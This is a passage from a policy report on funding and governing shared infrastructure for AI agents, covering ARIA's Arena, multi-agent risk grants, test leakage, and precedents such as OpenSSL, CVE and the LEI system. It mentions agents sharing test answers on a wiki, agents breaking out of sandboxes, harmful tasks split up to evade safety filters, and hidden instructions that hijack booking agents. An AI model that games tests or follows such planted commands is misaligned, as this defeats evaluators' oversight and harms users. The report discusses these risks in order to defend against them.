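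ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including a University of Edinburgh system for reasoning about security and Dovetail, which designs rules for interactions automatically. Others deal with the physical world. The company Matta is supplying manufacturing data, and a Cambridge team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements. The two theory teams are studying whether developers can build confidentiality into AI and whether models can learn to give checkable proofs with their answers.

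Theory work has started more slowly than ARIA planned, and the rolling call is still open to bids for all three research centres. Three of the seven tooling projects have leaders who also ran one of the 14 short discovery projects that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026. This early funding seems to have helped ARIA find teams that could start quickly.

ARIA requires funded teams to release their new software under the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences because it expects few people to adopt proprietary tools. Teams keep ownership of anything they had already built and can ask to withhold results in exceptional cases. Arena competitors can keep their methods secret during a season but must publish a winning agent to collect the prize.

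Counting the whole budget as spending on AI safety would be misleading. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a question-and-answer document from ARIA, says "this is not an AI safety programme" and warns that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. The tools could still protect people from fraud and data leaks, but research on why an agent might pursue goals its user never intended would fit better in another ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI.

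### Inside the Arena

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while "red teams" will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses in them. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and has published an initial specification for comment. It originally planned to open the Arena in October 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027.

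ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) proposes scoring usefulness and security separately. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks but leaks private data in 20, while agent B completes 60 and leaks data in one. If each leak cancels out 1.5 completed tasks, A wins by 60 points to 58.5. If each leak cancels out two, B wins by 58 to 50. A single score would hide the choice of how heavily to count leaks, so ARIA plans to show both results on the same graph, where a bank and a museum could weigh them differently and choose different agents.

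ARIA's early plans set aside £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. If seasons are quarterly, as the call for proposals suggests, the initial £8 million would cover six. Prizes attract teams that would never apply for a grant, but they also give competitors a reason to cheat. ARIA asked its partner to plan for agents breaking out of their sandboxes, entrants using fake identities to climb the leaderboard, theft of rivals' methods, and attacks that knock the Arena offline.

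Tests with real products and payments should be more informative than tests on a mock site, but they also make a containment failure more serious. ARIA plans a safety committee to give independent opinions on matters such as how to disclose flaws and whether a challenge could encourage harmful abilities. Given the incidents of summer 2026, the committee would be more useful if it could also stop a challenge.

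### Research on many agents at once

Agents that pass tests individually can still cause harm together. For example, a dangerous job could be split into pieces that each look harmless, without triggering any agent's safety filter. In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in offering up to $10 million for research on risks from many interacting agents, with support from Google's charitable arm. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists two grant tiers, of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The funders expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

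Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* identifies the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck. Researchers need environments large enough to resemble a real market, with agents that behave like the most advanced ones. These requirements conflict because advanced agents are expensive to run. If a simulation had 10,000 agents that each called a model 500 times at one cent a call, one run would cost $50,000, and 20 runs would use up the largest grant. Schmidt Sciences therefore welcomes work on smaller models that imitate advanced ones, though researchers would have to show that the smaller models fail in the same ways.

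The call also covers identity, reputation and commitments between agents. The funders prefer testing and strengthening existing protocols to designing replacements, because network effects make established protocols hard to displace. This is practical, but it could leave researchers patching weaknesses that a new design would avoid. The funders expect market forces to solve some of these problems and want to fund work on the ones that companies neglect.

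### Leaked tests and shared blind spots

Once a test is public, AI companies may collect it along with the rest of the web and train new models on it. A model could then learn that a certain deal on the mock travel site is a trap without getting better at recognising traps elsewhere. Suppose an agent passes 60% of unfamiliar tasks and 95% of those it has seen. If 40% of the test has leaked, the agent scores 74% overall. An agent with internet access can also look for answers during the test, and OpenAI's agents shared test answers on the German wiki.

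Testers can keep some tasks private and change the names, prices and hiding places in others. A large gap between an agent's public and private scores then suggests that the public tasks leaked. But private scores also become less reliable if developers can keep trying. If a developer enters 20 versions of an agent in a test of 100 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 80%, the best version would score about 87% through luck alone. The host therefore needs to limit attempts.

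Using the same software everywhere can also spread its errors. Suppose an automated scorer misses 20% of harmful purchases. If three laboratories use scorers with unrelated errors, the chance that all three miss a particular harmful purchase is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all use the same scorer, it could be as high as 20%. AISI's *Transect* (2026) acknowledges that language models can misjudge transcripts, so the risk is realistic. Pilditch and colleagues add that evaluators can set up such an analysis in many ways, which makes it hard to reproduce.

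Laboratories can get most of the savings without sharing every part. If they use the same sandboxes and log format but write some scorers separately, they can check each other's results. People should also read a sample of the runs that passed, because a flawed scorer may pass runs that should have failed, and nobody would otherwise have a reason to look at them.

### Paying for maintenance

Test software needs constant work. Model providers change how programs connect to their models, sandboxes need security fixes, and old tests become too easy. Changing a test can also make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so maintainers have to keep old versions of the test or rerun old models.

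Maintaining shared tools seems harder to fund than launching them. Organisations including AISI, METR, RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation use Inspect Evals, according to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Inspect Evals*. Yet the project was asking for $50,000, or 0.5% of the funding in the multi-agent research call, to keep going while it looked for more varied funding. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, also on Manifund, a developer sought $10,000 for another month's work until long-term funding arrived.

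Grant programmes tend to favour new work. ARIA, for example, says it would rather fund new work than pay people to release existing software, though it will consider exceptions. Two appeals on a fundraising site show that widely used software can still lack steady income, but they don't show how common this is.

Inspect has government backing, which could weaken. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Inspect would still work if AISI lost access to those models, and its licence would let others take it over, though they would have to fund its engineers.

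### What to publish and what to restrict

The best level of access depends on the part of the infrastructure. Some tests would help attackers if they were fully open. For example, a collection of hidden instructions that reliably hijack booking agents is a useful test for developers, but fraudsters could use it too. Restricting everything would also be a mistake, because outsiders couldn't check whether the tests were fair or the software was secure.

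| Part | Suitable access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, sandboxes and log formats | Public | Outsiders can find flaws, and attackers gain little |
| Scoring rules and practice tasks | Public | Developers need to know what counts as a failure |
| Tasks in current use | The test's host only | Models could learn them if they were public |
| Working attacks on agents in use | Affected developers first, then the public | Developers need time to fix the weakness |
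| Tests of advanced hacking or biological skills | Approved testers | The tasks and solutions could teach dangerous skills |
| Transcripts | Public after editing | They may contain passwords, personal data or working attacks |

Restricted access gives the host power over developers. A small travel company whose agent fails a secret test can't tell whether the agent is unsafe or the scorer is broken. The host could let the company see the transcripts of its own failed runs and appeal to someone outside the host organisation. The host could also publish harmless tasks once it stops using them, so that anyone can check whether past results were fair.

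## How earlier shared infrastructure was built and paid for

Other widely used software ran short of money before Inspect Evals did. In 2014 OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that ran on a large share of the world's web servers, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. OpenSSL and four other shared systems are old enough to show who ended up paying for them and what went wrong.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

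OpenSSL's developers released the first version in December 1998. Companies adopted it because it was free and worked, and few paid anything back. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* describes a project with 11 developers who donated much of their time. The project's foundation employed one full-time developer and had never earned more than $1 million a year from consulting. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counts no full-time developers, perhaps because the one employee also had to do consulting work. Users had reported almost 1,500 problems that nobody had resolved. acmqueue estimated that $2,000 a year would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for a project with more than half a million lines of code.

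The Heartbleed flaw, disclosed on 7 April 2014, was a mistake in a feature that keeps connections open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If an attacker sent four letters and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the four letters and whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Walden cites an estimate that it exposed between 24% and 55% of popular websites that used encryption.

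Within weeks, on 24 April, twelve technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, joined the Linux Foundation in backing a fund for neglected software, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014). Five more companies had joined by the end of May. eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reports that the fund had raised $5.4 million by then, or about $320,000 per company. The companies could easily have afforded this before 2014, but each could use OpenSSL without paying.

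The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. Walden found that code changes rose from about 46 a month before Heartbleed to 169 after it. Of the 91 flaws the project reported between 2014 and 2016, 86 were in code that predated Heartbleed and that anyone could have inspected.

Walden can't fully separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity. The number of code contributors rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 after, and most of the newcomers weren't on the payroll. But about 60% of the 554 contributed only once, so they probably did little of the routine maintenance.

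The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) now has 21 staff and earns all its revenue from support contracts, while a separate foundation relies on sponsors and donors such as Bloomberg and Microsoft. According to OpenSSL's own statistics, the staff of these two bodies made 50% of the code changes and did 72% of the reviews in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals made 21% of the changes and did 2% of the reviews. Paid staff therefore seem to matter most for reviewing other people's work, and a more careful review might have caught Heartbleed.

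The agent components most like OpenSSL are shared code libraries, such as those that sign an agent's requests, and test frameworks like Inspect. MCP and A2A are less similar because large companies backed them from the start. Test software also differs in a more worrying way. Heartbleed was a public emergency that made companies pay for OpenSSL, but a faulty scorer that passes unsafe agents could go unnoticed for years, so a similar emergency might never come.

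### Let's Encrypt and free certificates

A website that uses HTTPS needs a certificate, a signed file that links its address to its public key. Certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. In 2015 most authorities charged for certificates, and website owners had to install them by hand. Only 39% of page loads used encryption, according to the Internet Security Research Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The group, known as ISRG, is the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, which gives certificates away. Its early team included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the University of Michigan.

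Let's Encrypt keeps costs low by issuing certificates automatically. Software on the website requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at the site's address. If the software completes the challenge, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. Browser makers increased demand for certificates by warning visitors about unencrypted sites. In many parts of the world, over 95% of page loads now use encryption, though ISRG doesn't claim sole credit.

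ISRG's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, show how its finances have changed.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.9 million | $1.0 million | −$0.03 million |
| 2020 | $5.7 million | $4.1 million | +$1.6 million |
| 2022 | $8.1 million | $6.5 million | +$1.6 million |
| 2023 | $5.2 million | $7.8 million | −$2.7 million |
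| 2024 | $9.6 million | $7.9 million | +$1.6 million |

These are small sums for the number of people who benefit. Let's Encrypt grew from 492 million websites to 762 million in a year, with a listed staff of 25 across all of ISRG's projects. ISRG's total spending in 2024 was less than two cents for each website Let's Encrypt served, and Let's Encrypt accounted for only about half of ISRG's spending in 2025.

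In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships supplied 40% of ISRG's income, grants 24% and other contributions 23%. Its ten-member board includes people from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Mozilla and the hosting company OVHcloud. Such companies have a commercial reason to help, because hosting is easier to sell with encryption included. But the funding is voluntary, and contributions fell by 37% in 2023. ISRG covered that year's deficit from its reserves, which dropped to $3.4 million, and a second such year would have used up most of what remained.

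In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in how it checked websites. A site that didn't replace its certificate in time risked becoming unreachable for some visitors. ISRG then developed a way for Let's Encrypt to tell a website's software to renew its certificate early.

Let's Encrypt's experience with revocation also bears on the choice between live checks and short-lived credentials for agents. It used to answer more than four billion live checks a day from browsers asking whether a certificate was still valid. Each check revealed which website a person was visiting, much as live checks with an agent registry would reveal where an agent had been. Let's Encrypt ended the service in August 2025 and now relies on published lists of revoked certificates. It is also cutting its standard certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45 by February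 2028, and already offers six-day certificates.

Let's Encrypt most resembles a system for issuing agents' signing keys. It is a poor guide to the cost of identity binding, because it checks only that someone controls a web address, and checking a passport or company record is harder to automate. At $1 a check, 762 million checks would cost almost 100 times what ISRG spent in 2024.

### Certificate Transparency and the power of browsers

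A browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list, so one careless authority can endanger every website. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued fraudulent certificates for google.com and other addresses. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental standard in 2013.

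1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects any certificate that doesn't come with enough of these promises.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The design also makes it hard for a log's operator to delete an entry secretly. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. The operator signs and publishes this last fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered any certificate. Proving that a certificate is one of n entries takes about log₂ n fingerprints. Let's Encrypt has issued over seven billion certificates, and a proof for a log of them all would need 33 fingerprints, or about a kilobyte.

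Logging exposes a certificate authority's mistakes, so authorities had little reason to do it voluntarily. But certificates are useless if browsers reject them, and Google's Chrome is the most popular browser. Google required logging for the most expensive type of certificate in 2015. It extended the rule to Symantec's new certificates in 2016, after Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission, and to every authority's new certificates in 2018. Apple adopted a similar rule later that year.

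A hotel that refuses agents without IDs loses honest customers. Google also avoided this kind of problem by applying its rule only to certificates issued after a date it had announced in advance, so existing websites kept working. The older unlogged certificates expired within a few years.

Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and other certificate authorities pay for their own logs, with no common budget, and browser makers decide which logs their browsers accept. This arrangement copes well with the loss of a single log. In 2021 one wrong bit, possibly caused by a cosmic ray, permanently broke a log that the certificate authority DigiCert ran. Websites kept working because browsers already required promises from more than one log.

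The system is weaker when nobody reads the logs. In 2025 Cloudflare learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued 12 certificates for its 1.1.1.1 internet service without permission, starting in early 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

A similar log could record every agent ID that a registry issues, so that a traveller could discover an agent registered in their name. But a list of people's agents would be sensitive, whereas most web addresses are already public. No company can require logging for agents as Chrome does for websites, because an agent can reach an airline through a browser, a direct connection or another agent. Card networks come closest, but they could require it only for purchases.

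### The CVE list and its single funder

In the 1990s security companies often used different names for the same software flaw, so a hospital with two warnings couldn't easily tell whether it had one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list to give each flaw a single number. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. Hundreds of organisations now assign numbers, often for flaws in their own products. MITRE runs the central system with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and a board from industry, government and research helps govern it.

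On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE list of software flaws would run out the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million, with an option to continue until 16 March 2026. Companies and governments around the world relied on the list, but a decision by one US agency could have stopped new entries overnight.

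The extension lasted 11 months, and CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before it ended. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say the programme now seems to have a protected line in CISA's budget. CISA describes it as fully funded, and the minutes of a January board meeting record that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The immediate danger has passed, but the money still comes from one government. A non-profit CVE Foundation formed during the crisis as a possible alternative home for the programme, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. Either could be a backup, though several competing lists could bring back the old confusion over names.

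A protected budget also doesn't guarantee that funding will grow with the workload. The list gained fewer than 7,000 flaws in 2016 and about 40,000 in 2024. The yearly number rose sharply again in 2026, when AI tools were making flaws much easier to find. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, but somebody has to identify which ones.

Software maintainers face a similar strain, because somebody has to fix each flaw that an AI tool finds. Many small projects still have no more paid staff than OpenSSL had in 2014, so faster discovery may only give their volunteers more flaws to fix.

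CVE is the obvious model for agent incident reporting, and its numbering would help when two companies describe the same error in different words. But a CVE number usually refers to a flaw in particular versions of a product, which its maker can reproduce and fix. An agent's failure may be harder to reproduce because it can depend on the model, the user's instructions and a web page that has since changed. CVE records flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, but an incident system also has to record what happened to people.

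### The Legal Entity Identifier

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms had dealings with which of its many subsidiaries. The leaders of the G20 countries called for a worldwide identifier for parties to financial transactions, and asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, to organise the work. The Board first set up a committee of regulators to oversee the system, then in June 2014 founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, to run it.

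A company gets its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) from one of several competing issuers, such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange. The issuer checks the company's details, against public records where possible, and charges a fee. It pays the Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF) $11 a year for each current identifier, according to GLEIF's *Payments* (2025). The charge was originally $20, and issuers also had to lend GLEIF $10 per identifier to help pay for its start-up, according to A-Team Insight's *LEI Foundation Fixes Fees to be Paid by LOUs*. GLEIF promised to repay these loans with interest. An agent registry could borrow from its first members in the same way if they were confident that more would join.

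GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* shows $18.6 million in fees, 15% more than the year before, and a staff of 65. GLEIF lost $0.4 million in 2025 and $1.1 million in 2024. The fees spread the cost over millions of companies, although four European issuers bring in about 40% of the total.

Most of the demand for legal entity identifiers (LEIs) comes from regulation. Since May 2025, for example, the Bank of England has required LEIs for payments between financial institutions in CHAPS, its high-value payment system. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) attributes recent growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulators, but growth in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates to issuers' marketing.

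Companies often get an LEI when a rule requires it and then let it lapse. GLEIF counted 3.1 million active LEIs in mid-2026, but only 62% were in good standing. The other 1.2 million records may be out of date, and at the full rate they would have brought GLEIF another $13 million a year. The renewal rate was 57.1%, ranging from 89.8% in Japan to about 2% in China. An issuer that reinstates a lapsed LEI must pay for the quarters it missed, up to three years' fees in total. This stops companies from saving money by renewing only when they need to, but it may also discourage some from renewing at all.

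When a website's certificate expires, visitors see a warning and the owner usually hears about it the same day. A company whose legal entity identifier (LEI) has lapsed may not notice until its next regulated transaction. This suggests that agent IDs would stay current only if hotels and airlines checked them at every purchase.

The LEI system resembles an agent registry in that regulators oversee competing issuers. But it identifies organisations, so it couldn't identify a traveller using an agent to book a trip to Lisbon. Its annual fees also suit companies better than short-lived software. At $11 each, registering 200 copies of an agent for one trip would cost $2,200. GLEIF offers discounts when a partner such as a bank has already checked the companies, with fees as low as 50 cents a year per LEI when there are more than a million. A registry could similarly charge a travel company far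 less for customers whose identities the company had already checked.

### Crises, compulsion and single funders

| System | What prompted it | Who pays | Who governs | What drove adoption | Main failure or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Need for free encryption code | Support customers, sponsors and donors | Its corporation and foundation | Free, useful code | Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years |
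| Let's Encrypt | Low use of encryption | Sponsors, grant-makers and donors | ISRG's board | Free, automatic certificates and browser warnings | Revocation of two million certificates in 2022 and a large deficit in 2023 |
| Certificate Transparency | DigiNotar break-in | Each log's operator | Browser makers | Browsers reject unlogged certificates | Logged certificates that Cloudflare missed |
| CVE | Conflicting names for flaws | US government | MITRE, CISA and a board | A common name for each flaw | Funding almost lapsed in April 2025 |
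| LEI | 2008 financial crisis | Registered companies, through issuers | GLEIF, under a committee of regulators | Financial regulation | 38% of identifiers not in good standing |

Only Certificate Transparency and the LEI began as responses to a crisis, but crises also brought OpenSSL its first serious funding and CVE a more secure contract. Let's Encrypt is the exception, because its founders raised money for a benefit that companies could see in advance, at a cost that a few sponsors could cover. Like those earlier crises, the intrusions of summer 2026 may have created a chance to raise money for agent infrastructure, at least for incident reporting. Speed matters if attention fades, and the fund set up after Heartbleed was announced within 17 days.

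Compulsion worked best where someone controlled access to something users needed. Browser makers controlled websites' access to visitors, and regulators controlled access to financial markets. Both also had their own reasons to act, since the DigiNotar attacker had targeted Google's users and regulators had struggled with Lehman. OpenSSL and CVE spread without compulsion because each was useful to a company as soon as the company adopted it. An agent ID is of little use to its first users, so it probably needs either a gatekeeper to require it or some immediate benefit.

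CVE depended most clearly on a single funder. Let's Encrypt had many, but their contributions fell together in 2023, and it was protected by its reserves. Fees give GLEIF steadier income, and they are easier to collect when a rule requires companies to register. Fees would work badly for incident reports because they would discourage people from reporting.

Five cases can't show that any of these arrangements causes success, partly because successful systems are easier to find than failed ones. Suppose that 20 such systems had started, 12 with a gatekeeper and eight without, and that 25% of each group had survived, leaving these five. Three of the five would have had a gatekeeper, so gatekeepers would look useful to someone who studied only the survivors.

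Extended validation certificates, which certificate authorities sold from 2007, were a partial failure that is especially relevant to agents. They cost more than other certificates because staff checked the buyer's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox removed the name after research found that it did little to protect users, who seldom noticed when it was missing. An airline's software would detect a missing agent ID every time, but the identity check would be worth paying for only if the airline treated agents without an ID differently.

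## How governments and companies could divide the work

Browser makers can put pressure on websites because they control websites' access to visitors, but no company has similar control over agents' access to the web. A government could apply that pressure by requiring agents to carry IDs, but it can also help in much less forceful ways. The table lists six public roles, starting with the one that gives a government the least control.

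| Role | Current example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opening government ID systems to verification | A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 | People without a digital ID can't use it |
| Monitoring | NIST develops security tests for agents | Companies withhold access, or the tests miss the real problem |
| Convening | NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 | Large companies send the most people and get their way |
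| Funding | The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports open-source protocols for agents | Grants pay for a launch and then end |
| Mandating | California and the EU require some developers to report serious incidents | The legal definition leaves out incidents that matter |
| Operating | US intelligence agencies planned to pilot a common identity service in autumn 2026 | A breach or budget cut affects every user at once |

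NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the security tests and the NSF's support. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the workshop drew more than 400 participants.

Mandating or operating shared infrastructure is harder to reverse than convening a meeting. A bad workshop wastes a day, but closing a public register would disrupt every bank and hotel that relies on it. A government should therefore want stronger evidence before it takes on a mandating or operating role.

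### What Chan would leave to companies

Chan argues that governments should take on only the two lightest roles for now. Companies can build most agent infrastructure themselves, but they can't confirm an official ID unless the government gives them a way to check it.

Chan's example is a business whose agent presents an official ID to win a supplier's trust. The government signs a digital record of the business's identity and publishes the matching public key. The agent shows the supplier this record, with proof that the business authorised it to act, and the supplier uses the key to check the government's signature. The supplier doesn't have to contact the government, so officials don't learn which agents it deals with. The government has to sign the record and publish the key, but private contractors can build the rest.

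Chan calls this step relatively cheap where digital IDs already exist. It would be harder in the US, which has no national digital ID and would probably have to combine driving licences from many states. Companies can check identities without government help, for example by comparing a passport photo with a video of the holder's face. But AI makes photos and videos easier to fake, while a government's digital signature is still very hard to forge.

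For everything else, Chan recommends monitoring. Consumer protection agencies would test new agents, and cybersecurity agencies would help organisations look for weaknesses. Other agencies would track how widely businesses use agents, especially in critical infrastructure.

Some of these tests could be simple. To check whether a booking channel treats agents equally, an agency could send it 1,000 identical requests through each of two companies' agents. If the channel refused 2% of the first company's requests and 9% of the second's, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. The channel's owner would then have to explain the gap, and might have a good reason for it, such as past fraud involving the second company's agents.

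Chan lists three stronger responses for governments if private infrastructure turns out to neglect users, security, neutrality, interoperability or systemic risk. They could bring companies together to develop standards, regulate the companies, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan adds that bringing companies together may be worthwhile even without evidence of neglect. Chan leaves to future research how much evidence would justify heavier intervention, so people who accept the whole argument could still disagree about whether one serious incident is enough.

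### What has happened since

Chan's piece mentions Google's A2A, which appeared in April 2025, but not the standards initiative NIST launched in February 2026. Chan probably wrote it between those dates, before the intrusions of summer 2026.

Those intrusions are the best evidence for a larger government role. Chan had warned that competing companies might share too little information to manage systemic risks, and the lack of a common channel between OpenAI and Hugging Face looks like an example.

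The case shows a gap, but it doesn't show that a government would fill it well. OpenAI's staff missed warnings inside their own company, and a public body couldn't have fixed that. The UK's AI Security Institute also let agents reach real targets during a hacking test that same summer.

The evidence for government intervention on neutrality and interoperability is still weak. Several identity schemes overlap, but that's normal for a new technology. No study cited so far has found a company secretly favouring its own agents. Standards bodies are also doing the work Chan expected of them. Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation between agents.

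Companies have also kept building safety infrastructure for agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance and the identity company iProov are among those working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. Financial regulators set up GLEIF, so its involvement makes the division between public and private provision less clear.

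*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST in March. Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new regime, and trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. But commenters also repeatedly asked for shared infrastructure. Google asked for agent-specific benchmarks, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE.

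These requests fit the theory of public goods fairly well. Companies that are willing to build their own identity products want someone else to provide common tests and incident records. But companies lose nothing by asking for public money, so the requests don't prove that they would refuse to pay for the tests and records themselves.

### The case for acting earlier

Waiting for proof of failure can be expensive when a system has strong network effects. Suppose replacing a bad ID scheme costs each member business $5,000. Switching would cost $5 million with 1,000 members and $5 billion with a million. People may not have evidence that the scheme is bad until it has a million members. One of Chan's examples supports this worry, since the US created its council for monitoring financial risks only after the 2008 crisis.

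Acting early carries the opposite risk, because a government may choose a bad design before anyone has tested it. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST picks will become the default that every other company has to build against. The case for governments to act early is therefore strongest for parts that don't commit anyone to a design, such as an incident centre, shared tests and keys for checking IDs.

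A government can also get a scheme past its adoption threshold by using the scheme itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that US agencies could gain a great deal from agents but hold back partly because of security fears. If so, the government may benefit enough from some infrastructure to pay for it alone.

US intelligence agencies may be about to try this. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called for a common identity system covering people, devices and agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies, and his office had invested in a shared identity service and planned to start pilots in the autumn. If the service uses open standards,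 suppliers will have a reason to support them, but a closed system for classified networks would do little for private businesses.

Hadfield and colleagues, who wrote up the August workshop, think industry can start adopting agent IDs without a new law. That claim is more convincing for banks and card networks than for hotels, so payment companies could sensibly go first. Governments could then see whether adoption spreads and consider a legal requirement only for riskier activities, such as renting AI chips.

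### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched the Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three pillars:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain.
3. Fund and carry out research on agents' security and identity.

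By early December NIST had published several documents on these subjects, though most consist of advice or definitions. Some of this work began outside the Initiative, so the table probably overstates what the Initiative has produced.

| Date in 2026 | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August and October | Two blog posts on agent identity | Advice |
| September | Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final |
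| October | Ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Voluntary |
| November | Report on the May workshop about incidents | Final |
| November | Classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them | Draft |

The classification is open for comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026). It should help companies describe the same attack in the same words, which pooled monitoring depends on. As of August, NIST had not yet released its planned set of practical resources on agent identity.

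The October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), are the most relevant to the summer's intrusions. NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, for what it used to call AI. The practices recommend that companies limit communication between agents to intended channels and prepare ways to stop agents quickly. They also recommend that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents, coordinate with anyone affected and notify the government. A company that followed this advice would have had good reason to act on the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

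The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. This responds to a real problem, because Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. But the definition treats anything an attacker tells an agent to do as "instructed". If an agent obeyed a hidden command to buy a ticket for M. Keller, the purchase alone would therefore not count as a control incident. A law that copied the definition would need a separate rule for hijacked agents.

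All of this advice is voluntary, as is the October guidance on sandboxes for AI tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls that guidance the federal government's most detailed on the subject. Voluntary guidance can still have practical consequences. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence government purchasing and the expectations of financial supervisors. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that courts may treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and that insurers may require it.

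NIST leaves most of the shared infrastructure for others to build. It does not commit in its documents to providing a register of agents, an incident database or an emergency shut-off. Companies are to write the protocols and decide whether to adopt them, and the NSF helps fund some of the open-source work.

### What laws now require

EU law requires two pieces of shared infrastructure: incident reporting under the AI Act, and a digital identity wallet that must be free for individuals. Neither requirement creates a register of agents or specifies who would pay for one.

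In the US, the three main proposals in Congress would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Those evaluations could produce tests that other developers can use. The proposals focus on dangerous models, and the main provisions Transformer describes don't include funding for agent registers or refund systems. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability could do more to get infrastructure built than a small grant, because developers would have to pay for some of the harm that tracing and containment could prevent.

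### Four ways to pay

Suppose an incident centre costs $10 million a year. Its warnings would help developers, as well as hotels and cardholders who will never pay for it.

A government grant is the simplest way to fund the centre, and it lets the centre publish its warnings to everyone. But taxpayers then pay for something that saves AI companies money, and legislators can end the grant in any budget.

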